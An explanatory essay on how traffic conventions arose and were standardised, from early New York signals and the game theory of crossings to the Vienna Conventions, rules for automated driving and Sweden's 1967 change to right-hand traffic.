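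Deaths helped bring signals to New York, as they had to London. Cars killed 221 pedestrians in New York in 1912, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, according to cultureNOW, an online guide to public art and architecture. But when the Fifth Avenue Association replaced Harriss's tower with bronze ones in 1922, people praised them for cutting the trip from 57th Street to 34th Street to 15 minutes. Cities also liked signals because they saved money. *History of traffic lights* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that automatic signals let New York move all but 500 of its 6,000 traffic officers to other work, saving the city $12.5 million.

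Nobody seems to have chosen signal colours by comparing crash counts. Doing so would have helped little, because either meaning of green works as well as the other, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right.

### What a signal adds to a crossing

Two drivers, A and B, reach a crossing at the same moment from different streets. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first and B's second.

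| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A crash costs each driver 100, getting through first is worth 1, and waiting is worth 0. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops, but nothing in the table shows the drivers which of the two to play. As in the left/right game, there is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver chooses at random. Suppose B goes with probability p. A then gets

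−100p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 101p

from going and 0 from stopping. The two are equal when p is 1/101, so in this equilibrium each driver goes 1 time in 101 and earns 0 on average. In about 98 per cent of meetings both drivers sit and wait. Exactly one goes in about 2 per cent, and they crash about once in 10,000 meetings. The rare crashes cancel out everything that the drivers gain when one of them does get through.

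Suppose a signal shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse the other half. If both drivers obey, exactly one goes at every meeting, so they never crash. Each earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. Neither gains by disobeying. A driver with a green light expects the other to stop, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so stopping earns 0 and going earns −100.

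The game theorist Robert Aumann described arrangements of this kind in 1974. A device that both players can observe picks the outcome, and each player does best by following it as long as the other does. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium. The signal needs no information about the drivers and could choose at random. It works because both drivers see linked lights and give them the same meaning.

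In the table, crashes play no further part once there is a signal, because a signal that favours one street is just as stable as a fair one. Harriss's tower gave the avenue a minute and a half and the side streets a minute. Ignoring the short yellow interval, a driver on the avenue earned 0.6 on average and a driver on a side street 0.4. Any other division would also have added up to 1 and produced no crashes. Someone had to decide how much of the time each street deserved, and the association that paid for the later towers was named after the avenue.

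Misreading is far more dangerous than an unfair division. Suppose that a share m of the drivers on the other street come from a city where the colours have the opposite meaning. When a local driver meets one of them, both go half the time and both stop the other half, so the local driver loses 50 on average. Over all meetings the local driver earns

0.5(1 − m) − 50m = 0.5 − 50.5m

which falls to 0 when m is 1/101. If more than about one driver in a hundred reads the lights backwards, the signal does worse than no signal at all. Real drivers look up and brake, and early signals usually had a policeman in charge, so the true threshold would have been higher. But the calculation shows why a private code could serve a city well until strangers began to arrive by car.

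### Choosing the colours

Experience inside each city could not have removed these differences quickly, because every safe crossing gave people more reason to trust the local code. The mismatch harmed travellers, but a city's officials answered to its residents. As travel grew, each city would have had more reason to match its neighbours, but it would still have had to guess which code they would adopt.

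Many people already connected red with stopping because of the railways, so some cities would probably have moved towards red and green on their own. *American engineering standards committee* (1922) records that thirty-nine people from government departments, trade associations and technical societies met in New York on 8 November 1922 to form a committee on colours for traffic signals. Its chairman was Charles J. Bennett, Connecticut's highway commissioner.

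At an engineers' meeting in the same city that year, A. H. Rudd of the American Railway Association objected to red exit lights in theatres, because an exit is a place of safety. Many of those present wanted yellow tail lights on cars. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety also asked for another colour at the back of the car in its *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924), so that red would mean only immediate danger. The argument was sensible, but about twelve million cars were already on American roads, and cars have kept their red tail lights.

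The 1924 conference settled on red for stop, green for proceed and yellow for caution, on signs as well as lights. New York switched to red for stop and green for go on 27 April 1925, according to Design You Trust's *Stunning Photographs of Bronze Traffic Signal Towers in New York City* (2024), though the date needs some caution because the source is a design and photography website. If it is right, the city changed its code four months after the conference, which had no power to require the change. According to the Library of Congress, the American Standards Association approved a national specification for signal colours in 1927, and red was always at the top from 1928. A fixed order helps drivers who cannot tell red from green.

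Stop signs did not follow the conference's choice of red for thirty years. Mental Floss reports that, according to Gene Hawkins, a civil engineer at Texas A&M University, no red material of the time would keep its colour outdoors. Highway officials also rejected red because drivers could not see it well at night. The signs were therefore yellow until the national standard changed to red in 1954. Any colour could have been chosen to mean "stop", but engineers could test which colours faded and which ones drivers could see in the dark, and experience did show which were better on those points.

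Even the bodies that wrote standards did not always agree. State highway officials published a manual for signs on country roads in 1927. The conference published another for cities in 1930, after a committee of the American Engineering Council had gathered detailed data on existing practice for it. The two manuals were much alike, but the city manual allowed red letters on the yellow stop sign. The highway officials and the conference soon formed a joint committee, which issued a single *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* in 1935.

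### Hoover's conference as a maker of rules

Travelling drivers had to cope with different rules as well as different signals. Hoover told the delegates in December 1924 that if he carefully followed either Washington's or New York's regulations, "I could be arrested and convicted on a dozen counts" on the way from one city to the other. A driver in that position is not reckless, and no punishment would make him safer. In *Uniform Traffic Rules for United States Highways Is Great Need*, Hoover describes the same problem as one of crowding, since three people in a township had needed no traffic rules to stay out of each other's way.

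The committee on traffic control thought the confusion had damaged respect for the law in general. It wrote that almost every driver occasionally broke some rule because many rules were unreasonable or impossible to enforce. Drivers had come to trust their own judgement instead, and the differences between places made this worse. The committee wanted the rules of the road to be the same in detail across the country. Local rules could vary, but only on common principles, so that a motorist from St Louis would know what to expect in Cleveland.

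Other bodies, including the Council of National Defense and the International Police Conference, had already tried to standardise the rules. The committee praised their work but found that too few states and cities had adopted their recommendations. Hoover's conference had more weight because a cabinet member led it and the people who would have to carry out its proposals helped write them. More than 900 delegates attended, according to Transportation History's *1924*.

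Hoover had set up eight committees six months earlier so that the delegates could spend their two days on remedies. Police and highway officials sat on them with car makers, insurers, engineers, town planners and trade unionists. The committees studied current practice in different places and the methods that had reduced accidents most. Hoover said that many of the proposals were already in use somewhere, but that no place used them all. The conference was a way to share that experience between places. It also had to reject some ideas. Hoover shook with laughter at a proposal to put giant crossword puzzles at railway crossings so that drivers would stop to look at them.

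Experience did not settle several questions, so the committee on traffic control had to choose. On speed, it considered whether the law should set an absolute limit, presume recklessness above a certain speed, or punish only reckless driving. For country roads it chose the second, which the conference then adopted as its 35-mile-an-hour rule. For hand signals it preferred a single gesture, an arm held well out of the car, whether the driver was about to turn, slow, stop or back. A more detailed code would have given more information, but more drivers would have got it wrong.

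At junctions without a signal or a designated through street, a driver was to give way to a vehicle arriving from the right at about the same time. Like a traffic light, this rule settles who goes first, but it needs no equipment because both drivers can see which of them is on the other's right. Giving way to the left would have worked as well. The rule fails when four cars arrive together from four directions, because each driver then has someone on the right.

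Most members wanted every new driver to pass a driving test, but six, including the chairman, Roy Britton of the Automobile Club of Missouri, would say only that tests might be desirable in congested districts. Massachusetts already had figures suggesting that strict licensing saved lives, but tests also cost money and kept some people off the road, and the members disagreed about how much those drawbacks mattered.

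### The Code and its contents

The 1924 conference asked for its principles to become law, and a committee of 34 began to turn them into a model code. Nathan William MacChesney, a vice-president of the American Bar Association, chaired the committee, and J. Allen Davis, a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, drafted the code. The committee compared existing state laws and a draft by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which writes model laws for the states, and tried to take the best provisions from each. It delivered its draft in January 1926, according to the conference's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926). The governors of 43 states sent official delegates to the second conference, which met from 23 to 25 March, made some changes and approved the Code.

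The draft consisted of three acts. The first required owners to register their cars and prove their title to them, and gave each state an office to keep the records and to collect, analyse and publish accident statistics. The second set a minimum age of 16 for a driver's licence and 18 for paid chauffeurs. It required the state to examine every new applicant, but allowed it to excuse people who had already driven satisfactorily for a year. The state could take a licence away, and had to do so for certain serious offences.

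The third act regulated driving. It required vehicles to keep to the right and set rules for meeting, following, overtaking, turning and signalling. These rules are mostly conventions. The act also contained restraints, which its penalties were mainly meant to enforce. It banned drunk and reckless driving, kept the presumption of 35 miles an hour for open country and set lower ones of 15 in congested districts and 20 in residential ones. It also prohibited red or green lights visible from the front of a car, presumably so that nobody would mistake a car for a signal.

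The Code required drivers to report serious accidents, and garage keepers to report damaged cars, within 24 hours. The garage reports would have given the state another way to learn of crashes that drivers didn't report. The Code therefore included part of the process for correcting it. The conference used that process in 1930, when it revised the Code based on experience in the states that had adopted it and put car theft in a separate act.

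### Voluntary law and compulsory signs

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety shared Coolidge's view that traffic law belonged to the states, so the Code had no force in a state until its legislature passed it. The conference's pamphlet from the early 1930s, *Uniform Traffic Laws*, counted 34 states that had adopted the Code "in whole or substantial part" or had revised their laws in harmony with it. Those states followed the Code to very different degrees, and no state ever adopted it in full.

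The pamphlet prints letters from governors, who gave several reasons for adopting the code. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania, which passed its version in 1927, was pleased that a law on vehicle titles had shrunk the market for stolen cars and lowered theft insurance rates. He also wanted drivers from other states to find familiar rules. Floyd Olson of Minnesota pointed out that people no longer drove only near home. Neither governor gave a crash count in these letters.

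The conference claimed that the experience of these states was convincing evidence that the Code limited the toll of traffic accidents. But by its own national figures, American traffic accidents killed 33,500 people in 1931, and deaths per 1,000 cars were also rising. The pamphlet attributed this partly to faster cars and the lack of proper licensing in most states. Without a careful comparison of similar states, nobody could say how many more people would have died under the old laws.

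*Uniformity Wanted*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Post about the 1930 conference, reported that motorists from neighbouring states had less trouble with the rules in California, which had made its laws uniform statewide, than with those at home. But state legislatures kept rewriting and rearranging the Code as they adopted it. In 1979 the committee that maintained the Code needed 262 pages to explain how the states' versions of its chapter on the rules of the road differed. Many of the differences were probably in wording that no driver would notice. The committee last updated the Code in 2000 and then ran out of money.

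For thirty years states could depart from the 1935 manual and its successors on signs and road markings, and some did so in dangerous ways. In 1965 Senator Ribicoff, who would soon lead the hearings on car safety, complained about how states marked no-overtaking zones. Most painted a solid line in the centre of the road, but Pennsylvania used only signs, and Georgia painted a yellow line on the shoulder. A driver from another state who looked for the centre line there would not find it, and could pull out into oncoming traffic believing it was allowed.

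Under the Highway Safety Act of 1966, a state that did not follow national safety standards could lose 10 per cent of its federal highway aid. The Department of Transportation adopted the manual as one of those standards, so signs, signals and road markings had to substantially conform to it, and states now have two years to adopt each change. Conformity to the manual was easier to demand than a uniform code of law, because highway departments own the signs and can replace them on a schedule, and legislatures do not have to debate details such as the colour of a line.

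The system could then change a convention everywhere at about the same time. The 1971 edition of the manual required yellow for every centre line between opposing streams of traffic and kept white for lines between lanes going the same way. Highway departments did most of the repainting between 1971 and 1974, and had until 1978 to finish.

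## The Vienna Conventions of 1968 and their amendment

American states had to conform to the national manual on signs and markings because Washington could withhold highway money. No one has that power over independent countries, so drivers who cross a border depend on treaties, which each government is free to join or ignore. In the titles of these treaties, "Convention" means a formal agreement between countries, not a convention in Lewis's sense.

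### From Paris to Vienna

The first of the treaties that led to the Vienna Conventions was signed in Paris on 11 October 1909. It covered the construction of motor vehicles, the terms on which countries would admit foreign ones, and road signs. As traffic grew, governments signed two more treaties in Paris on 24 April 1926, one on road traffic and the other on motor traffic. Neither dealt fully with signs, so governments signed a separate treaty in Geneva in 1931 to unify road signs.

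The Geneva treaty on road traffic of 19 September 1949 mainly covered what visiting motorists needed. A car had to carry a registration number and letters showing its home country, and members agreed to accept each other's driving permits on certain conditions. The treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, lists 103 parties, including the United States, which ratified it in August 1950. A separate text again covered signs, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Road Signs and Signals* lists only 40 parties to it.

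A conference in Vienna from 7 October to 8 November 1968 produced the two treaties that most people mean by international traffic law. According to the United Nations' records of the same names, the *Convention on Road Traffic* came into force on 21 May 1977 and now has 91 parties, and the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* came into force on 6 June 1978 and has 75. The United States has signed neither treaty.

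Britain signed both Vienna conventions on the day they opened but did not ratify the one on road traffic until March 2018, almost fifty years later. It has never ratified the one on signs. Where two countries belong to both the Geneva and Vienna conventions on road traffic, the Vienna convention governs traffic between them, but older treaties still apply elsewhere. When Britain ratified, it declared that the treaties of 1949 and 1926 would continue to apply to its Crown Dependencies and overseas territories until it extended the new one to them.

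### What the treaties fix and what they leave open

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires traffic to keep to the same side on all of a country's roads but lets each country choose the side. The only exception is for roads used mostly by through traffic between two other countries, which may run on the other side. The treaty defines "direction of traffic" as the right-hand side if a country's own law requires drivers to let oncoming vehicles pass on their left, and as the left-hand side otherwise. Other articles use this term so that one rule works in every country. For example, drivers must overtake on the side opposite to the one appropriate to the direction of traffic, which is the left in France and the right in Britain.

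Countries that drive on the right must require drivers at junctions to give priority to vehicles coming from the right, the rule Hoover's committee chose in 1924. Countries that drive on the left may decide for themselves. On steep mountain roads too narrow for two vehicles to pass, the driver going downhill should normally pull in. Lewis used this rule as an illustration, and New Zealand's officials preferred to leave the matter to courtesy.

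The signs treaty fixes the meanings and order of the traffic lights much as the Americans had settled them, but it lets countries choose between versions of some signs and markings. A warning sign may be a triangle with a red border or a yellow diamond with a black one. A stop sign may be a red octagon or a circle with a red rim and a red triangle inside. Road markings may be white or yellow. A country must use the same version of a sign everywhere, so its residents need to learn only one, but foreign visitors may still meet signs that their own countries don't use.

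Governments could also opt out of particular provisions by entering a reservation when they joined. Austria kept its flashing green light, which warns that the green phase is about to end. Cyprus kept green backgrounds for its motorway signs. Brazil, where traffic drives on the right, entered a reservation to the road traffic treaty so that people with permits from countries that drive on the left must take a road test before driving in Brazil. It apparently doubted that a clear local rule was enough for these drivers to switch sides safely.

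In May 2025 the United Nations circulated a new text for the whole signs treaty that removes some of the alternatives, including the circular stop sign. It is due to take effect on 12 November 2026, except in Chile and the Netherlands, which rejected it. Members will have taken 58 years to agree on the shape of a stop sign, although neither shape would have cost any country much beyond replacing its signs.

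### Crash evidence and the needs of border traffic

The preamble to the road traffic treaty gives two aims, to make international traffic easier and to increase safety through uniform rules. The articles can be roughly sorted by aim.

Several of the treaty's rules exist only because people cross borders. Members must admit foreign cars that meet the treaty's conditions and accept their registration certificates. They may stop treating a car as a visitor after it has stayed for a year. If a foreign car is involved in an accident, the country where it happened can ask the car's home country for the information needed to identify the registered owner. This last rule helps the police after a crash, but it is needed because the car is registered abroad.

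Other articles correspond to familiar kinds of crash. They forbid overtaking near the crest of a hill or on a blind bend, unless marked lanes separate oncoming traffic. A driver may pass a car that has stopped at a pedestrian crossing only slowly enough to stop for someone on it, because the stopped car can hide a person crossing. Drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead. Police had been recording collisions of these kinds for decades, and it is reasonable to think the drafters had them in mind. However, the preamble cites no accident study, and the rule about hills could have come from ordinary driving experience.

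The treaty is weakest on the rules that are best judged by crash counts. Countries may set whatever speed limits they like and need not punish drivers who break its rules of the road. They need not enforce the rules for pedestrians either, except where people walking in the road would be dangerous or obstruct vehicles. When a 1993 amendment called for speed limits, Germany reserved the right to have none on certain kinds of road.

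This pattern exists partly because uniformity matters less for restraints. A French limit of 80 kilometres an hour and a German one of 100 cause no confusion if each country posts its own. Restraints also slow drivers down, so governments had a reason to keep control of them. The treaty therefore spread the rules that countries need to share, while each country had to learn from its own crashes how strictly to restrain its drivers.

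The treaty has little power over parties that ignore it. Article 52 lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, but about twenty parties have refused to be bound by that article. Countries still have their own reasons to comply with rules such as the meaning of traffic lights.

### How members amend the treaty

Article 49 sets out the amendment procedure, which the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) reprints in full. Any member may propose a change. The UN Secretary-General sends the text to all the others, who have twelve months to accept it, reject it or ask for a conference. If fewer than a third of the members reject it or ask for a conference, the amendment passes and takes effect six months after the twelve-month period ends.

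Governments that do not respond to a proposed amendment are counted as accepting it. With 91 parties, it takes 31 objections to stop an amendment at this stage. If it is stopped, the Secretary-General must call a conference, provided that fewer than half the parties have rejected the amendment and at least a third accept it or want a conference. The conference can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority, and it takes effect after another twelve months. Otherwise the proposal fails.

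Amending the convention is much faster than negotiating a new treaty, because an amendment can take effect without most governments doing anything. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic took eight and a half years to come into force because enough governments had to join it first.

Members who reject an amendment in time are not bound by it. This protects their independence but can undo the uniformity the treaty was meant to create. In March 1992 the Secretary-General circulated amendments from Poland, one of which required drivers joining a motorway to give way to those already on it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected that rule, and Finland declared it would not be bound by it. Norway preferred what it called the zip-fastener principle, under which cars from the two lanes take turns. The amendments came into force in September 1993, but a German driver entering Denmark could still meet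 a different rule at the slip road.

The eighteen months also don't include the time needed to write the text. UNECE's *Proposals for amendments to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* shows that a UN working party on road safety had finished the amendments that took effect in March 2006 before they went out to members in September 2004. (UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, does most of the UN's work on road rules.) One of the amendments added a definition of a cycle lane. A rule for AI agents made this way would often take effect after developers had replaced the version that prompted it.

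### The rule that every vehicle has a driver

Article 8 of the 1968 text requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The convention defines a driver as a person, whether in charge of a car, a bicycle or a herd of cattle. Norway entered a reservation against the duty of control when it joined, but for most members the two rules together seemed to rule out self-driving cars.

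Nobody in 1968 had to decide whether software could be a driver. The question became practical when manufacturers began to sell cars that could steer or brake automatically. If the car brakes before the driver decides to, it is not obvious that the driver is in control.

The first response was an amendment to Article 8, which the Secretary-General circulated on 23 September 2014 and which came into force in March 2016. Under the amended article, a system that influences how a car is driven is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international rules on vehicle equipment, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. This covered lane-keeping and automatic braking, but the car still needed a human driver.

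The second amendment removed that need. It was circulated on 14 January 2021, the United Nations recorded its acceptance a year later, and it took effect on 14 July 2022. Finland, Switzerland, Britain and the Netherlands accepted it in writing. The amendment added definitions to Article 1 and a new Article 34 bis, inserted after Article 34. Under these definitions, an automated driving system uses hardware and software to control a vehicle on a sustained basis. Control includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to events and signalling.

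Article 34 bis treats a vehicle as having a driver while such a system is driving it, provided the system complies with a country's technical regulations and any applicable international rules on vehicles, and its use complies with that country's law on how such vehicles may operate. The article has effect only within that country's territory.

If a car is lawfully driving itself in one member country and crosses into another that has passed no law on automated driving, a person has to take over, because the software does not count as a driver there. The treaty was originally meant to let a car that was legal at home be driven abroad, but its members have so far agreed only that each may allow automated driving within its own borders.

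Both amendments changed the requirement for a driver, which had worked for decades but had become an obstacle to new technology. Members changed it to permit that technology, not because the rule had caused crashes, and they did so before they had much experience of the effects.

The 1949 Geneva treaty has a similar rule in its own Article 8. Members proposed amending it in 2015 and 2016, but the United Nations record lists no acceptance. The United States is therefore still party to the unamended text, yet robotaxis carry passengers in its cities.

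### The automated driving regulations of June 2026

Article 34 bis determines when software may take the driver's place, but it contains no test of whether the software drives well. Another UNECE body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted two sets of technical rules on 24 June 2026 that are meant to supply one. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date and calls them the first international rules for fully driverless systems.

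The new rules belong to two agreements on vehicles, not to the Vienna treaties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes their purpose as removing technical barriers to trade. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the other member countries generally accept the approval, so manufacturers do not have to repeat the tests in every market. The 1998 agreement produces common technical regulations that members then put into their own law. It suits countries such as the United States, where the government does not approve vehicles before they go on sale.

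The committee of the 1958 agreement adopted UN Regulation No. 185, and the committee of the 1998 agreement adopted a Global Technical Regulation, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A country can therefore take part in the 1998 agreement without having joined the Vienna Conventions. At a meeting in January, the American representative said that her government intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The Chinese representative described a national regulation based on the same draft but with more detailed provisions. Common texts may therefore still lead to somewhat different national rules.

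UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main duties, which fall on manufacturers. Before a vehicle goes on the road, its maker must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence comes from test tracks, trials on real roads and simulations, which must meet their own credibility standards. The maker must also have an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks from the product's design to the end of its use.

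Once the vehicle is in use, it must carry a system that stores safety-related data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicle's performance and report on it. The system can record the seconds before a crash, and even a near miss that nobody would have reported, whereas officials in the 1920s never heard of many crashes.

The standard of the competent human driver will be harder to apply. Suppose such drivers have one serious crash in a million miles on a certain kind of road. If a system has driven 200,000 miles without one, that is weak evidence that it meets the standard, because a competent human would have about an 82 per cent chance of doing the same. Regulators will need to know how many miles the system has driven, on which roads, and how often people crash there. Few countries measure those crash rates well. Manufacturers will also be reporting on their own products, so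 regulators will depend on the auditors and the stored data to check the reports.

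## Sweden's change of driving side in 1967

The Vienna conference of 1968 left each country free to choose its side of the road, but by then every country on the European mainland kept right. Sweden had been the last to change, on 3 September 1967. Swedes had kept left since the eighteenth century, and this worked well enough among themselves. A model by the economist Peyton Young helps show whether crashes alone could have made them switch.

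### Drivers who learn from recent encounters

Young set out the model in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). People repeatedly play the same game with different partners. Before acting, each person looks at a sample of what others have done and chooses whatever would do best against it, which game theorists call the best reply. Occasionally someone does something else by mistake.

Take a country where everyone keeps left, and suppose that each driver remembers ten recent encounters and that one driver in a hundred keeps right by mistake. In the left/right game, keeping right is the better choice only if more than half of the remembered drivers kept right. If exactly five did, the driver has no reason to prefer either side and may choose right. At least five errors in ten encounters are therefore needed to tip a driver. The chance of exactly five is

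252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

where 252 is the number of ways to place five errors among ten encounters. Six or more errors add less than 1 per cent to this, so the chance is about 2.4 in 100 million for each sample.

According to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Sweden had 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles in 1967. If each vehicle had one driver, who drew a new sample every day, about one driver would switch to the right every three weeks. Some 20,000 others would keep right by mistake every day, so one more would make no difference. The next day that driver would almost certainly remember ten cars on the left and switch back.

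A switch is hardly more likely when the new rule is better. Suppose that keeping right together were worth twice as much as keeping left together. A driver who expects a share q of the others to keep right then gains 2q from keeping right and 1 − q from keeping left, so right is better once q passes one third. Four errors in ten are then enough to make a driver switch, and the chance of that rises to about 2 in a million. Four Swedes a day would switch, still far too few to notice among the 20,000. Collisions also discourage the better rule, because the people who try it first are the ones who crash.

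*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) has a more hopeful result for the very long run, from a related model. If people keep making occasional errors, society spends almost all its time in efficient conventions, meaning that no other convention would be better for everyone. But in a large population, the wait for enough errors to coincide can be far longer than any government would plan for. Young also notes that departures from a convention can tip a society if there are enough of them and they push in the same direction. The calculation above assumes independent errors, which mostly don't push in the same direction.

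Tipping is easier in small groups. In a village with a few carts, where everyone remembers the same ten encounters, five errors in a row could change everyone's mind. Neighbouring places could therefore settle on different sides and stay there as long as few people travelled between them. According to a 1903 Baedeker guide quoted by Marginal Revolution, traffic kept left in and around Rome and right in most other parts of Italy.

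Governments made several of the later changes on the same website's list. Most of Austria drove on the left until Germany annexed the country in 1938, and Hitler also made Czechoslovakia and Hungary drive on the right.

### Law as a focal point

The drivers in Young's model look only at what others have done. On the first morning under a new rule, all ten encounters a driver remembered would have been with drivers on the left, so the best reply would have been to stay there. To change sides, drivers have to act on an announcement instead of their own experience, and each has to expect the others to do the same.

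The legal scholar Richard McAdams explained how an announcement can have this effect in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*. A focal point is an outcome that stands out to everyone, or has what Lewis called salience. When people want to match their choices, a law that names one choice makes it stand out. Each person then expects the others to choose it, and has a reason to choose it too. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which McAdams wrote with Janice Nadler, the example is a new society whose drivers have no custom yet. The effect there does not depend on punishment, or on whether people regard the law as legitimate. McAdams has also used a one-way street sign as an example, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*

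Part of this has experimental support. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003), subjects played a game much like the one at an uncontrolled crossing, where each player would rather go first but both want to avoid a clash. Messages that pointed to one outcome tended to produce it, even when a mechanical device had openly picked the message at random. A message from another person worked significantly better than one from the device only when that person had earned the role on merit.

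*Compliance on the Cheap*, a review in The New Rambler, criticized the theory on the grounds that the same traffic signs work much better in some countries than in others. The reviewer was writing from a home town in India where most drivers seemed to treat stop signs as optional. If signs work by coordinating drivers, something else must explain why they work so unevenly. Part of the answer may be that a stop sign also restrains drivers, since a driver who can see that the road is empty saves time by rolling through. A driver gains nothing by being the only one on the wrong side of the road.

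Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complains that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. The same worry applies to focal points if scholars look for them only after they know which laws people obeyed. Other economists doubt that focal points are strong enough to coordinate people. *The Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, a later chapter on the subject, cites a 2008 paper by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich whose title includes the claim that "even minute payoff asymmetry may yield large coordination failures". If so, a public message may stop working once the parties care even slightly which outcome they get.

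Choosing a side of the road favours McAdams on this last point, because drivers care far more about all using the same side than about which side it is. Sweden was still a harder test than his new society, because its drivers were already used to driving on the left and liked it.

### The case for changing

The oldest clear Swedish rule for keeping left dates from 1734, according to *Tredje lagutskottets utlåtande nr 23 år 1963* (1963), a committee report of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. The report mentions as a curiosity that a 1718 ordinance told special mail carriers to keep right when they met. On narrow roads and bridges, whoever blew the horn first had priority.

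From the late 1920s on, official inquiries discussed moving traffic from the left to the right. In 1945 the first chamber of parliament voted for the change, but the second chamber voted against it, mainly because of the cost. An inquiry committee recommended the change again in 1954, over its chairman's objection. The committee found no technical reason to prefer either side. Foreign drivers' unfamiliarity with driving on the left caused a fairly small share of all accidents but a large share of those involving foreign vehicles.

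The committee's main reason was the growth of international traffic rather than the crash record. Motor vehicles crossed Sweden's borders about 865,000 times in 1952 and 1.09 million times in 1953. The committee expected a change to cause more accidents in the present generation and fewer in later ones, and warned that any estimate of the net effect would rest on loose assumptions.

Another reason for the change was that more than 90 per cent of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right. A driver who keeps left in such a car sits next to the kerb and has to pull far out to see past a lorry. Popular Science stresses the danger of this mismatch in its account of the change.

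Sweden held an advisory referendum on 16 October 1955, in which 82.9 per cent voted to keep driving on the left and 15.5 per cent voted to change to the right. About 53 per cent of the electorate took part.

By 1963 the number of cars had risen from about 0.6 million to 1.5 million, and the government forecast 2.8 million for 1975. Border crossings had roughly quadrupled in nine years. The minister for communications rejected attempts to use national accident statistics to show that one side was safer, because too many other things affect a country's road safety. He argued instead that, over thirty years, driving on the opposite side from Sweden's neighbours would cause many times as many accidents as the change itself might. No crash count existed that could confirm this forecast.

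He also argued that waiting made the change dearer. The successive estimates in the Riksdag report support him, although they use the prices of different years:

| Who made the estimate | Planned year of change | Million kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Committee appointed in 1939 | 1943 | 16 |
| Roads board | 1946 | 27 |
| Committee appointed in 1954 | 1959 | 215 |
| Inquiry that reported in 1961 | 1965 to 1967 | 340 |
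| Government bill of 1963 | 1967 | about 400 |

Over half of the inquiry's 340 million kronor was for buses, whose doors would be on the wrong side once traffic moved to the right. Information and training would cost only 8 million. The bill's 400 million came to about 200 kronor for each vehicle on the road in 1967, and the government proposed a special tax to pay for it.

Twenty-three members of the second chamber asked parliament to reject the bill. They said that nothing suggested voters had changed their minds, and that the cost would fall as trams disappeared. They also thought it unwise to spend so much when cars were about to change, since engineers in Detroit had already built automatically steered vehicles. The larger parties had agreed beforehand to make the change without another referendum, and the Riksdag approved it in 1963. The Riksdag's *Tredje lagutskottets utlåtande nr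 4 år 1967* (1967) records that a member was still asking for a postponement that year because of cost and safety.

### The morning of the change

In December 1964 the government set the change for Sunday 3 September 1967. A special commission planned the rest, and its proposals appear in the Riksdag's *Tredje lagutskottets utlåtande nr 56 år 1966* (1966). The commission chose five in the morning for the switch because there would be daylight and little traffic. Most motor vehicles were to stay off the roads from one until six so that workers could move signs, repaint markings and alter signals, but parts of Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö needed longer.

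Vehicles exempt from the ban, such as taxis and buses, were to stop for the ten minutes before five. The commission explained that clocks did not all show the same time and that drivers needed a moment to move across to the right-hand side. Without the pause, a taxi driver whose watch was two minutes fast could have moved to the right early and met an oncoming bus still driving on the left.

After the change, the main danger was people who forgot it. If one driver in a hundred kept left out of habit, then about one time in fifty when two cars met, one driver would be keeping left and the other right. Three members of the Riksdag wanted every car to carry a brightly coloured reminder on the windscreen for the first month.

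The commission also wanted low speed limits of 30 kilometres an hour in built-up areas and 60 outside them for the first three days, then 40 and 70 for at least a month, with 90 on motorways throughout. Most of the 29 bodies that commented thought the first limits too low. Bus operators complained that automatic gearboxes would keep shifting back and forth at 30. The roads board expected drivers to be especially attentive in the first days, which would slow traffic even without a rule.

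The national police board objected because very low speed limits would keep some people at home. It wanted everyone to get used to the new side together, since it would be risky for some groups to learn later than others. This was a sound point about conventions in general, because the first drivers to learn a new rule are safe only if the people they meet have learned it too.

### What happened to the crashes

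On the Monday after the change, Swedes reported 125 traffic accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Motor insurance claims reportedly fell by 40 per cent, then returned to normal within about six weeks. By 1969 accident rates were back at their earlier level.

Annual casualties had begun to fall before the change. A motion in the Riksdag (1968) gives 24,931 people killed or injured in 1965, 22,743 in 1966 and a provisional 21,000 to 21,500 in 1967. That is a fall of 9 per cent in 1966 and of 5 to 8 per cent in 1967. If the whole of the 1967 fall came in the last four months, and casualties in 1966 were spread evenly over the year, then casualties in those months fell by 16 to 23 per cent. Some of that fall may have continued the trend from 1966.

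The motion expressed no doubt that right-hand traffic had already saved many lives, but it attributed most of the decline in 1967 to stricter policing and to the information and training that came with the change. People's own caution is another likely cause. Drivers who overestimate a road's danger slow down and look twice, then relax as they get used to it. Some people probably also drove less for a while, as the authorities had predicted.

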